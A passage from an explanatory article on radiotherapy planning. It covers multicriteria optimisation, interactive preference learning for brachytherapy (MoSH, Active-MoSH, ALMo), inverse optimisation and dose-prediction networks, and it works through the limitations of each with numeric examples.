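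Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation-based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, tested Eclipse on ten patients with throat cancer. They selected 15 objectives, which means 46 plans by that rule, but used only nine of the sliders. Calculating and exploring the library took 40 minutes on average. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*, used an older version of RayStation and needed about five hours per plan for cancers behind the nose.

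A worse problem appeared when Howard and colleagues built the library ten times for the same patient with identical settings. They locked the limits for the spinal canal, the brainstem and the two higher-dose targets, then checked whether each library could still meet the aim for a group of swallowing muscles. Seven could and three could not. They suspect a random element in the optimiser. An oncologist given one of those three libraries would conclude that the aim was impossible and might give up on it.

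The limits entered at the start also determine which plans are in the library. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of stomach cancer, the planners loosened the most problematic organ limits when no plan could meet every limit. This happens before anyone uses the sliders, so an oncologist who joins only to explore the plans may not know which limits were loosened.

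### From the screen to the machine

The plan on screen may not be one that the machine can deliver. Many libraries store idealised intensity patterns, but the machine can only approximate each one with a limited number of shapes made by its metal leaves. The software then calculates the dose with a different, more realistic method. Craft and Richter say plan quality tends to suffer most when the dose has to curve tightly around an organ, as with brain tumours close to the optic nerves, which is also where the clinician has most reason to choose carefully.

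One solution is to convert the stored plans before blending them. But a blend then needs the leaf shapes of every plan in it, so blending five plans with 50 shapes each could require 250 shapes and make the treatment too slow. In a brain tumour case with 11 objectives, Craft and Richter cut one blend from five plans to three and changed the objectives by an average of only 0.8% of their ranges. They also proved, for one style of navigation, that a blend never needs more than two plans plus one for each locked objective. Locking many objectives can therefore make a plan harder to deliver.

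After the clinician has chosen, RayStation runs another optimisation to find a deliverable plan whose dose matches the one on screen. The user again has to set weights for how much the target counts relative to the organs. If the library holds idealised patterns, the software matches only the dose-volume curves, not the dose in each voxel. A hot spot could then move to another part of the bladder without changing the curve.

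The size of the gap varies a lot. For treatments in which the machine rotates around the patient, *Volumetric-modulated arc therapy using multicriteria optimization for body and extremity sarcoma* reports that the gap was often unacceptably large in an early version of RayStation. In Howard and colleagues' ten patients, mean organ doses changed by at most 0.7 Gy and maximum doses by at most 1.8 Gy. These changes are fairly small, but the 1.8 Gy rise was in the spinal canal and took one patient over the limit, which required a new plan.

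The final plan can also be better than the one on screen. *Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation Multi-Criteria Optimization-Based Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Wong, Leung and colleagues, 2024) found that RayStation's final plans had, on average, a 3.6% higher near-minimum target dose and a 2.0% lower rectal dose than the on-screen versions. RayStation's matching step penalises extra dose to an organ but not a reduction, which may explain part of the improvement. Whether the final plan is better or worse, the oncologist needs to check it again, because it differs slightly from the one he or she chose.

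Sliders still show the clinician far more than the other methods do. The dose map, dose-volume curves and metrics update in real time as the clinician trades one objective against another, and the clinician can lock whatever must not get worse. But the clinician has no slider for a hot spot that nobody listed as an objective, and cannot reach a plan outside the library's limits. Craft warns that a planner using the sliders may stop at a plan that meets the prescribed goals when the oncologist would have chosen a different part of the surface. RayStation can also move through the library automatically by following a ranked list of goals, which is close to the Erasmus approach.

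### Adding a patient's own risk

Dose objectives usually describe an average patient. For lung cancer planning, Schubert and colleagues added a prediction of each patient's risk of radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung. They trained their model on 69 patients, and it uses breathing capacity, current smoking status and two measures of lung dose.

They didn't trust the prediction enough to treat it as equal to the dose objectives, so they let the planner set a trade-off rate, ε (a different quantity from the caps above). For each one-point fall in predicted risk, each dose objective may worsen by at most ε/100 units. When ε is near zero, the software accepts only reductions in risk that barely worsen the dose objectives. When ε is very high, the software treats risk like any other objective. The planner can choose a low ε for a model that has had little testing and a higher one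 for a patient in particular danger.

Across 19 past patients, the predicted risk fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, while the mean heart dose rose by 1.7 Gy. The drop in risk is the model's own prediction, so it doesn't show that fewer patients would have become ill.

The near-minimum dose to the tumour region fell by only 1.2 points on average, but the drop was alarming in some patients. In one, the dose fell by 17 points in exchange for a 2.4-point reduction in predicted risk. The exchange rate protected only the two listed dose objectives, for the heart and the spinal cord. Target dose was a constraint, so the software could reduce it freely down to the permitted minimum. A clinician would need to check the target dose as well as the risk score before accepting such a plan.

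The model also wrongly predicted that more lung dose would lower smokers' risk, so following it would have meant giving them more radiation. Schubert and colleagues therefore left current smokers out of the analysis.

### Cutting hundreds of plans to a handful

Nobody can compare hundreds of plans properly, so some systems choose a few to show. Ehrgott and Shao (2013), in *Multi-objective Optimization for Supporting Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning*, say a good selection should be small, contain no two nearly identical plans, and include a plan similar to each one on the surface.

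In *A Decision-Support Framework for Structuring and Reducing Large Multi-Objective Solution Sets*, Cassimiro, Jones and colleagues generated about 210 proton therapy plans for each of 20 head and neck patients. They did this by varying the weights in goal programming, which penalises a plan for the amount by which it misses each goal. A median of 41.5 plans per patient met the clinical limits, and a median of four remained after dominated plans were removed. The software then grouped similar plans and picked one from each group, which still left a median of four. Most of the weight settings produced unacceptable or redundant plans, which helps to explain why tuning weights by hand is frustrating.

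However, the four plans don't always give the oncologist four distinct choices. For the one patient described in detail, the "aggressive" and "robust" plans have identical results on all seven reported dose metrics, and the "balanced" and "conservative" plans also match each other. The oncologist would therefore have only two options on dose. The plans in each pair differ in how well they hold up when the weights change, which is useful to a software developer but makes little difference to the patient. Producing the plans also took about 46 hours of computing per patient, which rules out using the method for brachytherapy with the applicator in place.

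Chen and colleagues make the selection depend on the clinician's aims and limits. Their system gives no credit to a plan that breaks a limit, full credit for progress from the limit towards the aim, and less credit for going beyond the aim. It then looks for a small set of plans, *M*, that does well even for the least favourable preference weights:

maximise over *M* the minimum over all weights of (best score in *M* ÷ best score available).

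At least one plan on the screen should then be close to the best one for the oncologist, whatever weights she has in mind. She can change an aim or a limit to get a new set of plans. If she tightens the bladder limit from 601 to 550 cGy, every plan above 550 cGy disappears, including any she might have accepted for a large enough gain in coverage.

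## How does a system learn from a clinician's feedback during planning?

When an oncologist tightens the bladder dose limit, an ordinary optimiser only drops the plans that exceed it. Interactive preference learning also treats the change as evidence of what she wants. If she keeps asking for a lower bladder dose, the software infers that she gives the bladder a high preference weight and looks for more plans that suit that weight.

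Most systems of this kind go through the same loop:

1. Keep a belief about her weights, meaning a probability for each possible set of weights.
2. Show her a few plans.
3. Record her feedback, which may be a choice between plans, a ranking, or a new aim or limit.
4. Update the belief, so that weights that would have made her feedback likely become more probable.
5. Use the new belief to choose the next plans.

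Step 4 applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of *w* ∝ old probability of *w* × probability of her feedback if *w* is right.

The last factor is the likelihood. The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results afterwards so that they add up to 1.

A group at Stanford University has developed this approach furthest for brachytherapy. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, introduced MoSH, which selects a few plans after a clinician has set her aims and limits. They left the problem of changing those aims and limits during planning to future work. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, addressed this by adding the learning loop, and called the result Active-MoSH. ALMo, which produced the ten cervical cancer plans in the first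 section, adapts both methods to brachytherapy.

Active-MoSH and ALMo start each planning session with no preference for any set of weights, so they use nothing learned from earlier patients. This makes some sense because the right weights depend partly on the patient's anatomy, but the software then has only a few minutes of feedback to learn from.

### Scoring a dose against its aim and limit

To work out which plan a clinician would prefer, the software first has to put coverage and organ doses on a common scale. MoSH does this with a utility function built from the aim and the limit. For an organ, let

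*r* = (limit − dose) ÷ (limit − aim),

so that *r* is 0 at the limit and 1 at the aim. The score is then

- *r*, between the limit and the aim
- 1 + β(*r* − 1), beyond the aim, until *r* reaches a saturation point ζ
- 1 + β(ζ − 1), past the saturation point, however low the dose goes.

The software excludes any plan that breaks the limit by giving it a score of minus infinity. β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much credit a plan gets for beating the aim.

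The bladder's D2cc has an aim of 513 cGy and a limit of 601 cGy, which are 88 cGy apart. With β = 0.5 and ζ = 2, the scores are:

| Bladder D2cc (cGy) | *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Above 601 | Below 0 | Excluded |
| 601 | 0 | 0 |
| 557 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 513 | 1 | 1 |
| 469 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 425 or less | 2 or more | 1.5 |

Cutting the bladder dose by 44 cGy improves the bladder score by 0.5 between the limit and the aim, by half as much just below the aim, and not at all below 425 cGy. This stops the software from giving up tumour coverage to lower a bladder dose that is already low. But plans with bladder doses of 425 and 380 cGy then get the same bladder score. If the patient has had radiation before and the difference matters to her, the oncologist has to move the aim.

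The developers choose β and ζ, which affect which plans score well. MoSH and ALMo set ζ to 2. Active-MoSH uses ζ = 3.9 and β = 0.25, so a plan's score keeps rising as the dose falls to about 258 cGy, but at half the rate in the table. Chen and colleagues chose the larger ζ because they found it more reliable when clinicians could move the aims and limits.

### Learning from one choice

Suppose the oncologist must choose between two new plans. Plan A covers 97.5% of the target and gives the bladder 557 cGy. Plan B covers 92.5% and gives the bladder 469 cGy. With a coverage aim of 95% and a limit of 90%, plan A scores 1.25 on coverage and 0.5 on the bladder, and plan B scores the reverse.

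The following calculation is simplified. It combines the coverage and bladder scores in a weighted sum and keeps the aims and limits fixed. The weight on coverage can be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, all equally likely at the start, and the bladder gets the rest.

A common formula for the likelihood is

probability of choosing B = *e*^(score of B) ÷ (*e*^(score of A) + *e*^(score of B)).

The better plan B scores, the more likely she is to choose it, but she may still choose A. If she chooses B, the belief changes as follows:

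| Weight on coverage | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of choosing B | Belief at the start | After one choice of B | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The first entry after one choice is 0.33 times 0.59, divided by the sum of the corresponding products for all three rows.

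The software learns little from one choice. Even an oncologist who gives coverage a weight of only 0.25 would choose plan A 41% of the time under this formula, so a single choice of B could easily be noise. Multiplying every score by five would describe a much more consistent oncologist, and one choice would then move the belief to 0.58, 0.33 and 0.09, about as far as four choices move it with the original scores. Only data can show how consistent clinicians are, and the software learns too slowly or too quickly if the developers misjudge it.

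*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) makes the extreme assumption that people answer without error, so choosing B once would permanently rule out a coverage weight of 0.75. This is very efficient, but if someone clicks on the wrong plan, the software can never get back to the right weights. The paper also describes a Bayesian alternative by Sauré and Vielma that allows for mistakes.

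The last column of the table assumes that the clinician makes four independent choices. Showing her plans A and B four times wouldn't make her choices independent, because she would probably give the same answer each time for the same reason. The software needs to keep finding new plans that give her a similar choice.

### Rankings

A clinician who ranks five plans gives the software more information than one who picks a favourite from two. The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula above to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: she picks the best plan, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. If *s*₁ is the score of the plan she ranks first, *s*₂ the score of the second and so on down to *s*ₖ, the probability of the whole ranking is

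Π*ⱼ* [*e*^(*s*ⱼ) ÷ (*e*^(*s*ⱼ) + *e*^(*s*ⱼ₊₁) + … + *e*^(*s*ₖ))],

where Π*ⱼ* means multiplying the terms for every position *j*. With two plans, this is the formula for a single choice.

If three plans score 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5 under some set of weights, the probability that the clinician picks the first plan from all three is 0.43, and the probability that she then picks the second from the remaining two is 0.62. The probability of this full ranking is the product, 0.27, compared with 0.17 if she ranked the plans at random. If she ranks them this way, those weights become more probable relative to weights that made the ranking less likely.

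### Moving an aim or a limit

In Active-MoSH, the clinician doesn't rank anything. She moves one aim or limit, and the software converts the move into a ranking of the plans on the screen, which it can then put through the Plackett-Luce formula. The conversion depends on what she moved:

- If she moves an aim, the plans closest to the new aim rank highest.
- If she tightens a limit, the highest ranks go to plans that meet the new limit, starting with those closest to it.
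- If she loosens a limit, the highest ranks go to plans close to the new limit, within the range that it has just opened up.
- If she changes nothing, the software becomes more confident in the current aims and limits.

Suppose an oncologist is comparing four plans with bladder doses of 491, 482, 450 and 439 cGy. If she lowers the aim from 513 to 440 cGy, the software ranks them 439, 450, 482, 491, which seems right. If she instead tightens the limit from 601 to 500 cGy, it ranks them 491, 482, 450, 439. Chen and colleagues reason that plans near the new limit are the most useful for understanding what the tighter limit requires giving up, but this order doesn't suit an oncologist who wants the lowest dose she can get.

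They also timed each kind of feedback, in a user study where people chose AI-generated pictures for magazine covers:

| Feedback | What it tells the software | Mean time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two plans | Which of the two is better overall | 2.8 seconds |
| Moving one aim or limit | Which metric matters now, and what value to look for | 9.7 seconds |
| Ranking every plan shown | The order of all the plans | 11.5 seconds |
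| Ranking only the top three | The order of the best plans | 16.7 seconds |

Ranking three pictures took longer than ranking all of them, probably because people first had to decide which three to rank. The times varied a lot, and comparing two dose maps takes much longer than comparing two pictures, so ranking all of them may not be faster in a clinic.

The best argument for having the clinician move aims and limits is that her changes identify the problem. Two brachytherapy plans can differ on seven metrics at once, so her choice between them doesn't show which difference decided it. Lowering the bladder aim shows that she was thinking about the bladder. The drawback is that she has to come up with a number, while in a pairwise choice she only needs to recognise the better plan.

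### Choosing which plans to show next

The software learns nothing from a question if every plausible set of weights predicts the same answer. Many systems therefore choose the question with the highest expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty about the weights. An older approach, volume removal, chooses the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the remaining weights.

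In the earlier example, the uncertainty about the three weights starts at 1.58 bits, and the choice between plans A and B removes 0.017 bits on average, or about 1%. A more extreme pair would remove more. Suppose one plan covers the whole target but gives the bladder 601 cGy, the maximum allowed, while the other gives the bladder 425 cGy but covers only 90% of the target, the minimum allowed. That choice removes 0.063 bits, almost four times as much. But the oncologist may want neither plan, and she has spent time examining them while the patient waits.

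In each round, Active-MoSH shows the clinician plans that she might want to use and learns from her feedback on them. It looks for a small group of plans that includes a good one for each plausible set of weights. At the end, she can pick any plan from any round.

Other systems reduce the number of questions or simplify the learning. *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that collects the user's preference only once, shortly before the search ends. The user picks a favourite point from a predicted trade-off surface, and the software uses the rest of the search to look for a better solution near it.

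Heidari, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization Using ParEGO*, ask the user for feedback repeatedly but don't keep probabilities about the user's preferences. In the better of their two methods, the user picks a favourite plan, and the software takes the weights that produced it, changes each by up to 5%, rescales them and searches again. If the favourite came from equal weights on two objectives, the next weights all lie between 0.475 and 0.525. Because the search uses only the latest favourite, it responds immediately to a change of mind, but also to a careless click. Heidari and colleagues tested the method on a standard mathematical problem, with a simulated user who always picked the best plan so far. They didn't test it with clinicians.

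### Building a pool of plans

MoSH can offer a clinician five good plans only if it has a larger pool to pick them from. It builds the pool with the help of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that takes the plans computed so far and predicts the result of a setting that the software hasn't tried, along with how uncertain the prediction is. For brachytherapy, a setting is a combination of caps for the epsilon-constraint method from the previous section. MoSH repeats four steps:

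1. Draw a set of weights at random.
2. Use the model to find the setting that could score best under those weights, with some extra credit for uncertainty so that the search also tries unfamiliar settings.
3. Compute the real plan for that setting.
4. Add the plan to the pool and update the model.

To reach plans that lie in a dent in the trade-off surface, the search replaces the weighted sum with a Chebyshev score, which depends mainly on the plan's worst weighted shortfall:

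score = −max*ₖ*(*w*ₖ × shortfall*ₖ*) − γ × (sum of all shortfalls).

The shortfall on an objective is the distance between the plan's score and the ideal, and γ is a small number. With equal weights, the previous section's three plans, with values of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), have largest weighted shortfalls of 5, 3 and 5, so this method selects the middle plan, which no weighted sum could select. This matters for brachytherapy because Chen and colleagues found a dented surface in the clinical case they used for simulations.

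The Chebyshev score also changes the earlier belief update slightly. If the ideal on both objectives is the top score of 1.5, choosing plan B once moves the belief to 0.41, 0.33 and 0.25, instead of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

Chen and colleagues prove that, averaged over the weights, the best plan in the pool gets ever closer to the best possible plan as the pool grows. The results can still be bad for unusual weights. The researchers would have preferred a worst-case guarantee, but aiming for one directly took up to 20 times as long per plan on a test problem with two objectives, and the results were no better.

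### Picking the few to show

The second stage cuts the pool to a handful of plans. The goal, as in the previous section, is a set that contains a nearly optimal plan even for the least favourable weights. The obvious method, adding plans one at a time and always taking the one that most improves the worst case, can fail badly. The table gives a small example, with each plan's score under two sets of weights shown as a share of the best score available.

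| Plan | Favouring coverage | Favouring the bladder |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If there is room for only two plans, P and Q are the right pair because together they satisfy both kinds of oncologist. The one-at-a-time method instead starts with R, because its worst case is 0.1, compared with 0 for P or Q alone. Whichever plan it adds next, the worst case stays at 0.1.

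MoSH avoids this with an algorithm called SATURATE. The algorithm sets a target level, say 1, and adds plans one at a time, each time choosing the plan that brings the average over all sets of weights closest to the target. Values above the target are counted as equal to it in this average. Here the algorithm adds P or Q first and then the other. If it needs too many plans to reach the target, it lowers the target, and if it reaches the target easily, it raises it.

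The method is guaranteed to do at least as well in the worst case as the best possible set of *k* plans, provided that its own set may contain more than *k*. With 100 possible sets of weights, the theorem could allow up to 28 plans to match the best set of five, which is far more than an oncologist would want to look through. Results in experiments were much better than the guarantee, with five plans keeping over 99% of the utility of the whole pool across several applications. That figure uses simulated preferences and the developers' own utility function, so it shows that the selection loses very little by the software's own measure. It does not show whether an oncologist would find the same five plans sufficient.

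### Learning the limits as well as the weights

Active-MoSH uses the same two stages but draws weights from the updated belief when it builds the pool. After several requests for a lower bladder dose, most of these weights favour sparing the bladder, and so do most of the new plans. The second stage still accounts for the full range of weights, so a few wrong inferences shouldn't remove every alternative from the screen.

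The software also keeps an estimate of the aims and limits themselves. Chen and colleagues assume that people enter numbers imprecisely, so the software treats each entry as a noisy measurement of the value the clinician has in mind. Suppose its initial estimate of the bladder limit is 601 cGy, give or take 30, and it treats the clinician's entries as accurate to within about 30 as well. If she enters 550 cGy, the estimate moves to the midpoint, about 576 cGy, give or take 21.

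That is reasonable for an aim, which is a wish, but much harder to defend for a limit. The search draws its limits from this belief, so it can still look for plans at 570 cGy after she has entered 550. If an oncologist sets a limit because the patient's bladder has already had radiation, the software should enforce it exactly. ALMo's way of learning is safer here because it updates only the weights and uses the aims and limits as entered.

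Both systems also assume that the clinician has fixed preferences, which her feedback gradually reveals. But clinicians often find out what they want by seeing what is possible. An oncologist may ask for 98% coverage, see what that does to the bowel, and decide that 94% is enough. These systems apply Bayes' rule in a way that gives her first request the same weight as her last, so she has to give feedback several more times to outweigh a preference she has given up.

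Learning helped in simulations. When Chen and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random ones, the plans fitted the simulated user's preferences much less well, and showing randomly chosen plans also slowed the search. But the simulated user was programmed with an ideal plan and moved the aims and limits towards it by fixed rules. The experiment therefore shows that the method works for people whose behaviour roughly matches its assumptions.

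### Checking for overlooked plans

A clinician who has steered towards one region of the trade-off surface may wonder whether there was a better plan just outside it. Active-MoSH has a separate component, C-MoSH, to check this. It takes the best plan so far, slightly relaxes the limit on one objective, keeps all the other limits, and searches for a plan that does better on another objective.

If the oncologist loosened the bladder limit from 460 to 470 cGy for the invented patient from the previous section, she would see target coverage rise by 0.4 percentage points. If the limit were already 560 cGy, she would see no gain from loosening it and could stop worrying about it, because no plan for this patient covers more than 99% of the target.

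Computing every possible plan would take too long, so C-MoSH uses the Gaussian process to find promising ones. It looks for the highest expected improvement,

average of max(new value − current value, 0),

over the values that the model considers possible. If a new plan is equally likely to raise coverage by one point or lower it by one point, its expected improvement is half a point, because the formula counts the loss as zero. Uncertain plans can therefore look promising even when the model predicts no gain on average. The software runs the search ten times and discards results that break the limits or fail to beat the current plan.

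Chen and colleagues had trouble finding suitable plans to show, especially in the early rounds. An empty result means only that the search found nothing better. C-MoSH also relaxes one limit at a time, so it will miss a plan that needs slightly more dose to both the bladder and the bowel.

### ALMo's version for brachytherapy

Active-MoSH allows one change per round, to keep things simple for the user. An oncologist with a patient under anaesthetic is likely to want to move several sliders at once, and ALMo lets her. It turns each move into its own ranking and averages the likelihoods:

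likelihood = *v*₁*L*₁ + *v*₂*L*₂ + …,

where *L*₁ is the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking from the first move and *v*₁ is that move's share of the total change in utility. If she changes the bladder aim enough to shift the utility by 0.6, and the coverage aim enough to shift it by 0.2, the two moves get shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Because the formula averages the likelihoods instead of multiplying them, moving four sliders doesn't count as four separate pieces of evidence.

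Most of ALMo's other additions save time. Before the oncologist sees anything, ALMo takes three steps to reduce the 4,096 combinations of caps described in the previous section.

ALMo begins by making a rough reference plan, which the optimiser needs because of how it approximates D2cc, the lowest dose within the hottest 2 cubic centimetres of an organ. Suppose that region of the bladder consists of five equal voxels with doses of 500, 520, 540, 600 and 640 cGy, so D2cc is 500 cGy. The average of all five is easier to optimise, but at 560 cGy it is well above D2cc. Leaving out the two hottest voxels lowers the average to 520 cGy. The software must choose which voxels to leave out before it has computed the final plan, so it uses the reference plan as a guide. With an earlier tool, a clinician had to make the reference plan by hand. ALMo gradually allows more dose in the hot-spot regions until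 one organ reaches its aim, then uses the resulting plan. This reference plan can be fairly poor because the later steps search well beyond it.

Next, ALMo identifies which organs will limit the treatment. In one patient, the bladder may lie against the applicator while the rectum is well away from it, so only the bladder needs a range of caps. With four caps each for one limiting organ and three hot-spot regions, there are 256 combinations instead of 4,096. On five past cases, this step took about 32 seconds on average and identified the same organs as a much slower search.

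The third step converts the aims and limits into caps for the optimiser. If the reference plan has a bladder D2cc of 500 cGy, approximated as 520, ALMo estimates the cap for an aim of 513 cGy as 520 × 513/500, or about 534. It then adjusts the cap in small steps until the real D2cc is close to the aim, and does the same for the limit. The estimates were usually within 8% of the intended values.

ALMo then computes a coarse grid of plans between those caps and fills the gaps by interpolation, so that MoSH can search quickly using its random weights. ALMo still computes the real plan for every setting it picks. To save more time, it optimises on a sample of about 500 voxels from each structure, but uses the full resolution of the scan for the metrics the oncologist sees.

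### Controlling hot spots

Clinicians don't normally outline the places where brachytherapy hot spots tend to form, so ALMo outlines these regions from the geometry of the applicators. It draws a ring around the target and calculates the dose from the two ovoids alone. These applicators usually sit closest to the vaginal wall, so the part of the ring where this dose is highest becomes the vaginal mucosa region and the rest becomes the cervical region. A third region is the tissue within a set distance of the needles.

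Each region has its own sliders, and the oncologist can ask for less dose to the vaginal mucosa without anyone outlining it. But the regions are approximate and will be wrong if an ovoid sits in an unusual position.

The starting limits are also worth checking. Chen and colleagues took the aims and limits for the bladder, rectum and bowel from national recommendations, but those for the hot-spot regions come from internal quality criteria. The threshold for a hot spot is twice the prescription, or 1,400 cGy, yet the starting limit for D2cc in all three hot-spot regions is 1,600 cGy. A plan can therefore meet every limit while 2 cubic centimetres of the vaginal mucosa receive 1,500 cGy. The aim of 800 cGy steers the search towards plans with lower doses in these regions, but an oncologist who wants to rule out a hot spot of that size has to lower the limit herself.

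## What changes when the system learns from past plans or takes written instructions?

ALMo and Active-MoSH learn from the clinician during planning and start afresh with each patient. Three other designs use less direct feedback. The first infers preferences from plans that a hospital has already approved. The second uses past plans to train a network that predicts the dose, sometimes with sliders for adjusting the prediction. In the third and newest, a language model operates the planning software, and the clinician types or speaks requests such as "improve sparing of the parotid" (a salivary gland near the ear).

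All three can spare the oncologist from choosing weights. But the weights, or something that serves the same function, still exist, and she may not be able to see or change them.

### Working backwards from an approved plan

Inverse optimisation starts with an approved plan and searches for the weights that would have made it optimal, whereas an ordinary optimiser finds a plan from given weights.

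For the invented patient from the section on steering, a weight of *w* on the target led to a plan with *u* = 4√((1 − *w*)/*w*), where *u* is the percentage of the target that misses the prescribed dose. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = 16/(16 + *u*²).

If her oncologist approved a plan with 98% coverage and 480 cGy to the bladder, *u* is 2 and the weight must have been 0.8.

Real plans are rarely optimal, though. Suppose the planner ran out of time and the oncologist approved 98% coverage with 500 cGy, which is 20 cGy more than necessary. No weight makes that plan optimal, so the method settles for the weight that minimises

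gap = score of the approved plan − best score possible with that weight,

where lower scores are better. The answer is about 0.85, and an optimiser using that weight would give the same patient 98.3% coverage and 497 cGy. The planner's lack of time now looks like a preference for coverage, and the software will apply it to future patients.

With many past plans, the software can look for the one set of weights that makes the total gap smallest. This works if the plans reflect the same priorities. If one oncologist protected the bladder and another favored coverage, the resulting weights may suit neither. The plans also don't record why anyone approved them, so the software can't distinguish a very low bladder dose chosen because the patient had earlier radiation from any other low dose.

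Target-based preference learning uses reference values as well as weights. ("Target" here means a goal for a metric, not the volume being treated.) A plan gets a penalty only for metrics that miss their reference values, and the software infers the size of each penalty from past choices. Suppose the reference values are 98% coverage and 440 cGy, and the oncologist preferred a plan with 98% and 480 cGy to one with 96% and 440 cGy. She accepted a 40 cGy miss to avoid a two-point miss in coverage, so each percentage point must matter more to her than 20 cGy. An oncologist can check a statement like that much more easily than a weight of 0.8.

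In *Human-like AI-based Auto-Field-in-Field Whole-Brain Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Jafar, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of working backwards from approved plans. Whole-brain treatment needs only two opposing beams, and RayStation can build the plan from a few settings, including one for the priority of target coverage. For each of 70 past patients, a script tried different combinations of four settings and kept the one that best reproduced the approved plan. The researchers then trained small networks on 55 of these patients to predict the settings from the size and position of the brain, eyes and lenses. The predicted settings produced clinically acceptable plans for 14 of the other 15 patients.

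A planner can read and change the predicted settings in RayStation. But the networks can only reproduce the hospital's past planning choices, and the researchers didn't examine whether a different coverage priority would have been better for any of those patients.

### Predicting the dose, with sliders

A dose-prediction network takes the patient's scan, outlines and prescription, and predicts the dose to each voxel. In a step called dose mimicking, an optimiser then looks for machine settings that deliver a dose close to this prediction. Nobody has to infer the weights, because the predicted dose already contains a compromise between treating the target and sparing the organs.

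That compromise comes from the training plans. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues, 2026) points out that several different plans can be clinically valid for the same anatomy. A standard network trained on one plan per patient tends to predict an average of the valid plans, which blurs the sharp drop in dose at the edge of the target.

Gao, Arberet and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, added sliders so that a planner could choose between styles. Their network predicts doses for head and neck cancer, and it has one slider for how even the target dose should be and others for the organs. During training, the software sets the sliders at random and penalises the network by

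|slider value × organ's mean dose in the reference plan − organ's mean dose in the prediction|.

If the reference plan gave the parotid 25 Gy and the slider is at 0.8, the penalty pushes the prediction towards 20 Gy. Other penalties keep the whole prediction close to the reference plan and make it look like a realistic dose, so the predicted parotid dose may not fall all the way to 20 Gy.

The 20 Gy figure comes from multiplication, and no clinician made that plan. All the reference plans came from a single model in RapidPlan, a commercial Varian tool that predicts dose-volume curves from past plans. The sliders therefore vary one planning style, and the network has not learned how oncologists with other preferences would plan the same patient.

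The prediction takes about 30 milliseconds, and displaying it takes another 1.5 seconds. For one patient, Gao and colleagues made finished plans from two slider settings. The setting that favoured sparing organs lowered the maximum spinal cord dose from 38.3 to 34.2 Gy and the mean dose to the nearer parotid from 23.4 to 22.0 Gy. It slightly raised the mean doses to the lips and oral cavity.

LaDose, a network built by Boyer-Chammard and colleagues, needs no special training for its controls. It learned from 753 plans that five hospitals had delivered. It first predicts the dose from the scan alone, then adds the target outlines, then the organ outlines. The software measures how much each addition changes the result and multiplies that change by a number the user picks. If adding the organ outlines lowered the parotid dose from 30 to 28 Gy, a scale of 4 would in principle lower it to 22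 Gy. In practice, the software applies the scale to a compressed version of the dose, over 20 steps, so the effect is much harder to foresee.

The effect was also small. Raising the organ scale from 1.4 to 4 lowered the predicted near-maximum dose to the spinal cord by 0.82 Gy and the mean parotid dose by 0.48 Gy, but it also lowered the near-minimum target dose by 0.53 Gy. One scale covers all the organs, so an oncologist can't ask for less dose to the parotid alone. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may find the scales hard to interpret and suggest linking them to dose-volume metrics. In their blinded review, senior clinicians accepted 14 of 15 automated plans without edits, but they didn't move the controls.

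Another option is to tune the network to each hospital. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues describe a system, Any2Any, that does this with an extra round of training. The preference is then built in, and the clinician has nothing to adjust. This approach assumes everyone at the hospital wants the same balance, and each new hospital needs its own round of training.

### When no plan can deliver the requested dose

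Moving a slider changes the predicted dose at once, but the prediction may be physically impossible. Suppose the invented patient's oncologist moves the sliders until the screen shows 98% coverage with a bladder dose of 440 cGy. The best achievable plans give either 98% coverage with 480 cGy or 96% coverage with 440 cGy. The optimiser has to miss at least one of the two figures on the screen, and which it misses depends on its own weights, which the sliders don't show.

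In LaDose, the optimiser penalises organ doses above the predicted dose, but for the target it uses the prescribed dose instead of the predicted one. Gao and colleagues also take the target's objectives from the prescription. A slider for the target can therefore affect the finished plan only indirectly, by changing how much dose the organs are allowed. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues warn that predicting too low an organ dose can make the optimisation fail.

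The gap between prediction and plan can be large. Gao and colleagues' predicted and achieved dose-volume curves differed by an average of 2.9 Gy for the larynx and 5.4 Gy for one of the salivary glands under the jaw. With RapidPlan, the average difference was 6.3 Gy for both. As with a slider library, the oncologist has to check the final plan again.

The hidden weights can affect how well a plan meets clinical criteria. In *RadOncGym*, Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let a language model adjust 12 of them for 60 head and neck patients, each with ten predicted doses. The model tried to reduce the average amount, in grays (Gy), by which a plan missed ten clinical criteria. Compared with setting every weight to 1, it cut the average miss by 0.61 Gy and raised the share of plans that met every criterion from 13.0% to 20.5%. The model increased the weight on the highest-dose target in 96% of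 cases and reduced the weight on the brainstem in 88%.

No clinician asked for those changes. The goal counts one gray too much in the brainstem the same as one gray too much in a parotid, although the first could do far more harm. Lowering the brainstem's weight may be sensible when its dose is well under the limit, but an oncologist can't tell from an average whether her patient's dose was.

### Turning words into settings

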